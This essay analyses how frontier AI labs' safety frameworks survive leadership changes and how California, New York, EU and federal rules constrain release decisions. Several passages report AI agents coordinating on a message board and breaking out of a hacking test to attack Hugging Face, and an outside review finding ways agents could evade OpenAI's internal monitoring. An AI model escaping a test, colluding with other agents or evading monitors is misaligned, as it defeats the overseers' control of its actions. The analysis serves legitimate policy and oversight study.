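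The publication date doesn't show when Google finished the tests, and the framework doesn't require it to publish them before a release. On 30 September the company was still strengthening its safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development, according to Riley. The framework also allows this, because Google can accept weaker protection when a model's audience is limited. On the public evidence, Argon's release followed the framework, but outsiders can't check the most important step, the governance function's approval before the Fairwind release.

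Google held this model back from the public for 13 days, even though its flagship model was months late. That counts in the new leadership's favour, but the framework may not be the reason for it. OpenAI had staged the release of GPT-6 Astra in much the same way four weeks earlier, and Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release.

Google's reporting improved before Kavukcuoglu took over. Hassabis was in charge both during the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card and in November 2025, when the lab published a separate framework report for its next flagship (Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025)). The new leadership continued this practice.

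The people below the top leadership may explain this better than anything in the governance section. Anca Dragan and two co-authors introduced the first FSF in 2024 (Dragan and colleagues). On the day of Argon's general release, she and a colleague, Raluca Ada Popa, presented Google's safety work in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). OpenAI had lost most of its comparable staff by then. If Dragan's group left Google, we would learn more about how firmly the lab has adopted the framework than we have from Hassabis's change of job.

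On 28 October, Google announced a stronger model with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" abilities (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). It made the model generally available on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), less than a month after Argon's general release.

This pace puts pressure on one rule in version 3.1. Google must fully assess every new frontier model, but it has to fully assess a later version of an already assessed model only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or is materially better, and Google believes this could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The second condition leaves a lot to the judgment of people who are trying to release the model. Carbon shouldn't have qualified for this exemption, since Google introduced it as "our next frontier model". But if a lab releases a stronger model every few weeks,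 someone will eventually be tempted to call one an update to avoid a full assessment.

### Meta and xAI

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025 and has since reorganised its AI work into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. The framework assigned release decisions to a leadership team without specifying which posts. Such a rule formally survives any reorganisation because whoever takes charge inherits the power to approve releases, but it sets no specific standard for new leaders to meet.

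The Future of Life Institute found that Meta had retreated from earlier commitments to pause, which is a bad sign for the framework. But the finding isn't evidence that the reorganisation caused the retreat, because the institute made the same criticism of Anthropic, whose leaders hadn't changed.

xAI's framework was barely finished, in August 2025, before the company began to change. After the late card for Grok 4, xAI did better with its next model. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, it reported that it had tested the model before release for potential abuse, worrying tendencies and dangerous skills. It ran the tests on a "near-final" version, so they don't quite describe the model that went out, but this is much closer to what a safety framework is for.

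Founders and safety staff have since left xAI, and SpaceX has absorbed the company. Elon Musk founded both companies, so the merger didn't hand xAI to an outsider. The departures could matter more, because xAI had planned to make individual employees the "owners" of particular risks. That is a sensible way to stop everyone from assuming that someone else is watching a risk, but it works only if the company names a new owner each time one leaves.

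The bigger problem, which the institute's reviewers identified, is that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. Even a full set of risk owners could report that a model was dangerous and have no rule to cite against releasing it.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic is the only one of these labs with a clean handover of a safety post. In 2024, Sam McCandlish passed the job of Responsible Scaling Officer to Jared Kaplan, a fellow co-founder. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that October, but the officer kept the most important power, which is a say, alongside the chief executive, in whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

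The best-documented release after the handover was Claude Opus 4, to which Anthropic applied its stronger protections as a precaution. Anthropic kept the officer's post in the much larger rewrite of February 2026, and the officer must still approve the company's Risk Reports.

However, this was an easy test because one founder replaced another, under the same chief executive and with time to prepare. We can infer little from it about what would happen if an officer resigned in protest a week before a launch and the chief executive chose the replacement.

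The post also outlasted the commitment to pause, which it existed to enforce, and Kaplan defended dropping that commitment. The officer helps propose changes to the RSP. This makes sense because the person who applies a rule every day knows best where it fails, but it also means that an officer who finds a rule too hard to keep can help remove it.

### Did a named post last better than a team?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer post survived a change of holder, though the evidence is limited to one post that changed hands once. OpenAI left its Head of Preparedness post without an announced holder for about ten months. The difference seems to be that a vacancy would have held up Anthropic's releases but not OpenAI's. Anthropic's 2024 policy required the officer's approval for a release, while OpenAI's framework gives the Head of Preparedness no vote.

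By that reasoning, a group should last just as well if the release procedure depends on it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group fits this pattern, since it was still reviewing models in September 2026 after years of departures. The teams that OpenAI dissolved (Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment) had no required step in a release. A written step in the release procedure probably does more to keep a safety function in place than a title or a famous leader does, but it doesn't ensure that the people who carry it out will be willing to oppose a release.

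Google DeepMind complicates this a little, because its tests continued even though it names neither a post nor a team in its framework. But four months is too short to judge. Kavukcuoglu hasn't yet had to choose in public between a launch and an unfavourable safety finding, and every published version of the FSF dates from before the change. Google has produced a new version every seven to nine months, so the next could come soon. It would be a good sign if Google specified in that version who approves a release.

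| Lab | What changed | The framework before and after | The next major release | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Kavukcuoglu took over from Hassabis in August 2026 | Version 3.1, from April 2026, on both sides of the change | Gemini 4 Argon: Google assessed it against the framework's levels and released it in stages | A good start, but too recent to judge |
| Meta | Reorganisation into Meta Superintelligence Labs | A framework from February 2025 that leaves decisions to a leadership team; reviewers later found weaker commitments to pause | Not established | None possible on the release; the text names no post that could lapse |
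| xAI | Founders and safety staff left; SpaceX absorbed the company | Final version in August 2025; in 2026 reviewers found no link between thresholds and releases | Not established | None possible on the release; the rules were weak already |
| Anthropic | Kaplan took over from McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024 | The officer kept a say over safeguards; Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in 2026 | Claude Opus 4, the best-documented later release, got stronger protections | The post lasted, but the promise didn't |

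## Can law and outside oversight hold a lab to its framework?

Until 2026, a lab that ignored its own framework risked little beyond embarrassment. A California law that took effect on 1 January requires large labs to publish a framework and follow it. But the law lets the lab decide most of the contents, and a new leader can still rewrite a rule if the lab publishes the change and the reason within 30 days. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union expects more from labs that offer their models there.

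### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It applies in full to a company that took in more than $500 million in the previous year and has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, such a company must:

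- publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally;
- review the framework at least once a year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days;
- publish a report on each new frontier model no later than the release, with summaries of its risk assessments;
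- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

SB 53's rule on model reports is the clearest improvement on 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before publishing its model card. Calling a release "experimental" wouldn't exempt a lab from the rule, because under SB 53 a lab deploys a model whenever it lets outsiders use it, unless they get access mainly to develop or evaluate it.

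But California's law doesn't set a standard for how good a framework has to be. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that it basically requires a lab to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A lab that promises to fix jailbreaks within 48 hours breaks the law if it takes three days, but probably wouldn't if it had only promised to fix them "promptly." A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the lab to promise less.

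The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. Late amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million and exempted misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. CTech reported in August that OpenAI had annualised revenue of $40 billion, a rate at which the company takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. A lawsuit would still hurt a lab because it could expose internal emails and test results, and a lab preparing to sell shares would rather avoid a court dispute over its safety record.

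Before suing, the attorney general has to find out that something went wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The advocacy group expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, is more favorable. It treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules later, with companies designing their own practices and government bodies checking their claims. But it also accepts that California must strengthen its capacity to check those claims, so the two reports disagree less than their tone suggests.

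### Enforcement so far

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Reuters in February 2026 that his office was building an AI accountability programme.

Bonta's office has been more open about the break-in at Hugging Face than about the Midas Project's complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex. It opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office said the investigation covers incidents that resulted from the operations of OpenAI and its models, so it may lead to a case under SB 53, a case under another law, or no case.

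The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) also subpoenaed OpenAI in August, although Alabama has no frontier AI law. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) cites reports that the US Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers. No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026.

### A break-in that didn't count as an incident

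According to Mission Local, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents found a message board and used it to coordinate, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Yet Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The public learned of the attack because OpenAI and outside investigators chose to disclose it.

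The reason is California's definition of a critical safety incident. Most of the definition requires death, bodily injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage). Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. According to the Assembly committee, late amendments narrowed several kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm.

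An incident can count without victims if a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. There is an exception for tests designed to bring out that behaviour. It seems not to apply here, because OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking but not escape. KQED wrote that the models "were not told to leave the building". It is harder to say whether breaking out through a software flaw amounts to deceiving OpenAI. LawAI, which analysed the incident under three state laws, found the answer "far from clear".

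This is a defect because near misses are the most useful incidents to hear about. Aviation regulators collect reports of planes that almost collided so they can learn without waiting for a crash. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, drops that ban and repeats most of the duties in California's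 law almost word for word.

Where the two laws differ, New York's is mostly stronger. A lab must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, which gives officials some basis for rejecting a vague framework. It must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A dedicated state office, funded by the labs, will enforce the law and have the power to make rules (New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*). That office could matter more than the fines if it hires people who can read a system card critically. But New York copied California's definition of an incident, so its 72-hour rule might not cover the Hugging Face break-in either.

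Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The federal government may challenge all three states' laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal state laws, but Congress could override them, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

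The European Union comes closer to regulating the release decision. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. A lab that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to keep a safety framework, give it to the EU's AI Office, and go ahead with a model only if the lab judges the systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

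Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gains enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It will be able to restrict or withdraw a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a provider with an annual turnover of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for one violation. The lab still makes the first judgment about whether a risk is acceptable, but a regulator can demand the evidence and disagree.

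### OpenAI's second framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for these laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (FGF). OpenAI names it as its official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework continues alongside it and, according to OpenAI's announcement, includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore not be legally binding.

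| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident |
| Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | High and Critical thresholds | Almost the same thresholds, called Tiers 2 and 3 |
| Manipulation | Outside the framework | Covered, but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory |
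| AI self-improvement | Its own High and Critical thresholds | Part of "loss of control", with different tiers |
| A model with Critical cyber capability, still in development | Halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No duty to halt; development can continue if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity | Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale use | No such rule |
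| Changes to the document | The SAG advises and leadership decides | The SSC sees material changes; OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days |

The legal definition of harm has a far lower threshold, but this makes less difference than it seems to because OpenAI did not also lower the level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. It took the FGF's cyber and biological tiers from the Preparedness Framework, where it had written them for much larger disasters. Suppose a model helps attackers shut down a hospital network with well-known techniques, causing $2 billion of damage. The damage is large enough to meet the FGF's definition of harm, but the model could still be in Tier 1 for cybersecurity, the lowest tier.

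OpenAI's summary of the harm is also slightly narrower than California's, which includes serious injuries as well as deaths. But SB 53 counts a cyberattack as catastrophic only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, while the FGF also covers models that help human hackers.

The most important promises missing from the FGF are ones that people have fought over. It omits OpenAI's duty to halt work on a Critical model, which OpenAI arguably broke with Astra, and the rule on misalignment safeguards at the centre of the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint. If OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in the same way today, the Midas Project would find it harder to argue that OpenAI had broken the law.

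The attorney general could still try to enforce the Preparedness Framework. SB 53 defines a framework as a company's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, which describes the Preparedness Framework quite well, whatever OpenAI calls it. OpenAI also wrote that the Preparedness Framework and the FGF "together describe OpenAI's practices", and the FGF refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a release. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything a lab says about managing catastrophic risk. If OpenAI told the public that it was following the Preparedness Framework while knowingly ignoring it, the attorney general could sue over the statement without showing that the framework was binding. No court has settled these questions.

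A lab can have an innocent reason for keeping two documents. If it faces a fine for every broken promise, it may stop making ambitious ones, and a separate voluntary document lets it keep experimenting. Anthropic also split its commitments this way in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework for California and kept its RSP as a voluntary policy. The arrangement is defensible, but the better-known document is probably the less enforceable one.

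### A new chief executive wants to drop a threshold

Suppose OpenAI has a new chief executive. Its next model will probably reach the High threshold for biology because it can help novices make known biological weapons. The launch is 30 days away, and adequate safeguards will take three months. The chief executive proposes to delete the High threshold and keep only Critical, arguing that rival models already give novices the same help.

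Under the Preparedness Framework, the SAG reviews the proposal, but the chief executive can approve it whatever the SAG recommends. The FGF contains the same threshold as Tier 2, so OpenAI would have to change that document too. OpenAI has promised to present material changes to the SSC and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which lets them object but not vote. The SSC could still halt the launch under the agreements with the attorneys general.

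| Regime | What it forbids | What it permits | What it only makes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Launching in breach of the old text while it still applies; misleading the public about the change | Deleting the threshold, then launching | The new text and a justification, within 30 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same, plus a framework without enough detail | Probably the same | The same |
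| EU AI Act and Code | Offering the model in Europe if its systemic risks are unacceptable | Changing a threshold if the framework remains adequate | A summary of the framework; the AI Office sees more |
| US federal process | Nothing about frameworks | The change and the launch, unless the government steps in | Nothing |

California gives a lab 30 days after a change to publish its explanation, and the law has no waiting period before the change takes effect. If the chief executive deletes the threshold today, the explanation could appear on launch day. If the deletion comes a week before the launch, the public might not read the reason until three weeks after the launch. Model reports are due by the release, so an alert reader could notice that the biology section no longer mentions novices.

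The justification also has to be honest. If OpenAI changed the threshold to meet a launch date but wrote that it had become scientifically outdated, that could be a misleading statement about how the company manages risk. Proving it would take internal messages or a witness.

The main obstacle would be in Europe, where OpenAI would have to explain to the AI Office why it considers the risk of helping novices acceptable when it had treated the same ability as dangerous a month earlier. The chief executive might decide to launch in America first and argue with the AI Office later.

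If the chief executive instead deleted the Preparedness Framework's High threshold for AI self-improvement, even California's publicity rule might not apply, because that threshold isn't in the FGF.

The law makes it riskier for a new leader to delete a rule quietly, because someone has to sign off on a public reason and employees who know that reason is false can contradict it. A simple amendment requiring labs to publish a weaker rule 30 days before it takes effect would help much more. Labs would object that they sometimes need to fix a bad rule fast, but the state could allow immediate changes that add protection and delay only those that remove it.

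### Federal intervention

The federal government has affected releases more directly than any state, without relying on the labs' frameworks. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and said it did not require licensing. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare argued in October that the result was a licensing system in practice.

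This shows that a government can stop a release within days, but it is a poor model of oversight. A lab can read SB 53 to learn what it must do, but The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing arrangement. Outsiders therefore can't tell what standard a model has to meet or whether every lab faces the same one. Duball reported that companies were also starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump had set out.

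### What outside testers can find

Early access lets officials examine a model, but a framework also depends on what happens inside the company. In October 2026, METR published a test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents working on its own computers. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks on the test with deep access. They found several ways an agent could have avoided monitoring as the system stood on 21 July. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began.

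OpenAI now monitors all such runs, and all evaluations, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. METR deserves only part of the credit, because the Hugging Face break-in had already given OpenAI a strong reason to improve. But two people found in three weeks what no reader of OpenAI's system cards could have found, which is good evidence that access matters more than additional documentation.

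OpenAI invited the testers voluntarily. SB 53 requires a lab to describe how it uses outside assessors but doesn't require it to use them. In the FGF, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit" outside input. OpenAI now has outside assessors working inside the company, which goes well beyond that wording, but a new chief executive could end the arrangement without changing either framework.

Anthropic has written outside review of some Risk Reports into its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In 2025, METR reviewed a pilot report on sabotage risk, agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, and published its disagreements with parts of the reasoning. A company can't easily dismiss a critic who has read the full report and accepts its main finding. But the RSP is voluntary, so Anthropic can change the rules for these reviews.

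### Staff who speak up

Employees often know about a problem before any tester does, but OpenAI once gave them strong reasons to keep quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing staff had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

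Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had his signature on them. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it. The threat had probably worked without OpenAI ever carrying it out, since people could stay silent to protect their savings without anyone knowing.

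SB 53 now bans contracts and policies that stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. It also bans retaliation. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter. This gives a worried SAG member another route to the board, but a quarterly report is too slow when a launch is nine days away.

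The whistleblower protection in California's AI law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. A product engineer who overhears that the company skipped a test may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

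SB 53 also protects disclosures to only a short list of recipients, which leaves out journalists, other labs and independent testers. Tomek Korbak had heard that OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR. Even if that is true, SB 53 probably wouldn't protect those conversations. Nor would it protect public criticism of the company, which was most of what the 2024 agreements prohibited. California could add approved outside assessors to the list, which would protect frank conversations with testers without letting staff send trade secrets to anyone.

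### Should a company decide alone?

The basic argument for outside control is that the people who would suffer from a bad release have no say in it. If a lab releases a model that helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will never have bought its products. The lab would get the revenue but bear only a small part of the loss.

Some officials want to go beyond disclosure. In September 2026, the state legislators Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech called on the leading companies to negotiate an agreement on the pace of development, with independent verification (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). By early December, Bonta and a California state senator had introduced a bill to slow AI development with what CBS News called "speed limits" (*California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026)).

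One objection to government oversight is that governments don't understand the technology well enough. Singer and colleagues accept that companies hold much of the relevant expertise. Their own contributors illustrate the problem, since one has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, but another went to Anthropic and an adviser went to OpenAI. A regulator who can't judge a Safeguards Report may approve everything, or delay a model that defenders urgently need. This is a good argument against giving the job to an unprepared agency now, but a weaker one against ever having government oversight, because governments can hire specialists or pay testers such as METR. The UK's AI Security Institute has already found jailbreaks and misbehaviour in OpenAI's models before or around their release.

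The danger of misuse is harder to answer. An administration with power over releases could punish a company it dislikes, favour one that cooperates, or keep the strongest models for itself. Even honest officials could do damage by being too cautious. The June withdrawal doesn't prove that anyone abused the power, but the secrecy around the federal process makes abuse hard to detect.

That seems a reason to divide the power rather than leave it with the company. Independent testers could assess the model and publish what they find. A government agency could block the release only for reasons listed in law, and the lab could appeal to a court. Each of them could make mistakes. But a chief executive under pressure to launch would have to persuade someone outside the company, and an official who wanted to punish a lab would have to justify the decision to a judge.
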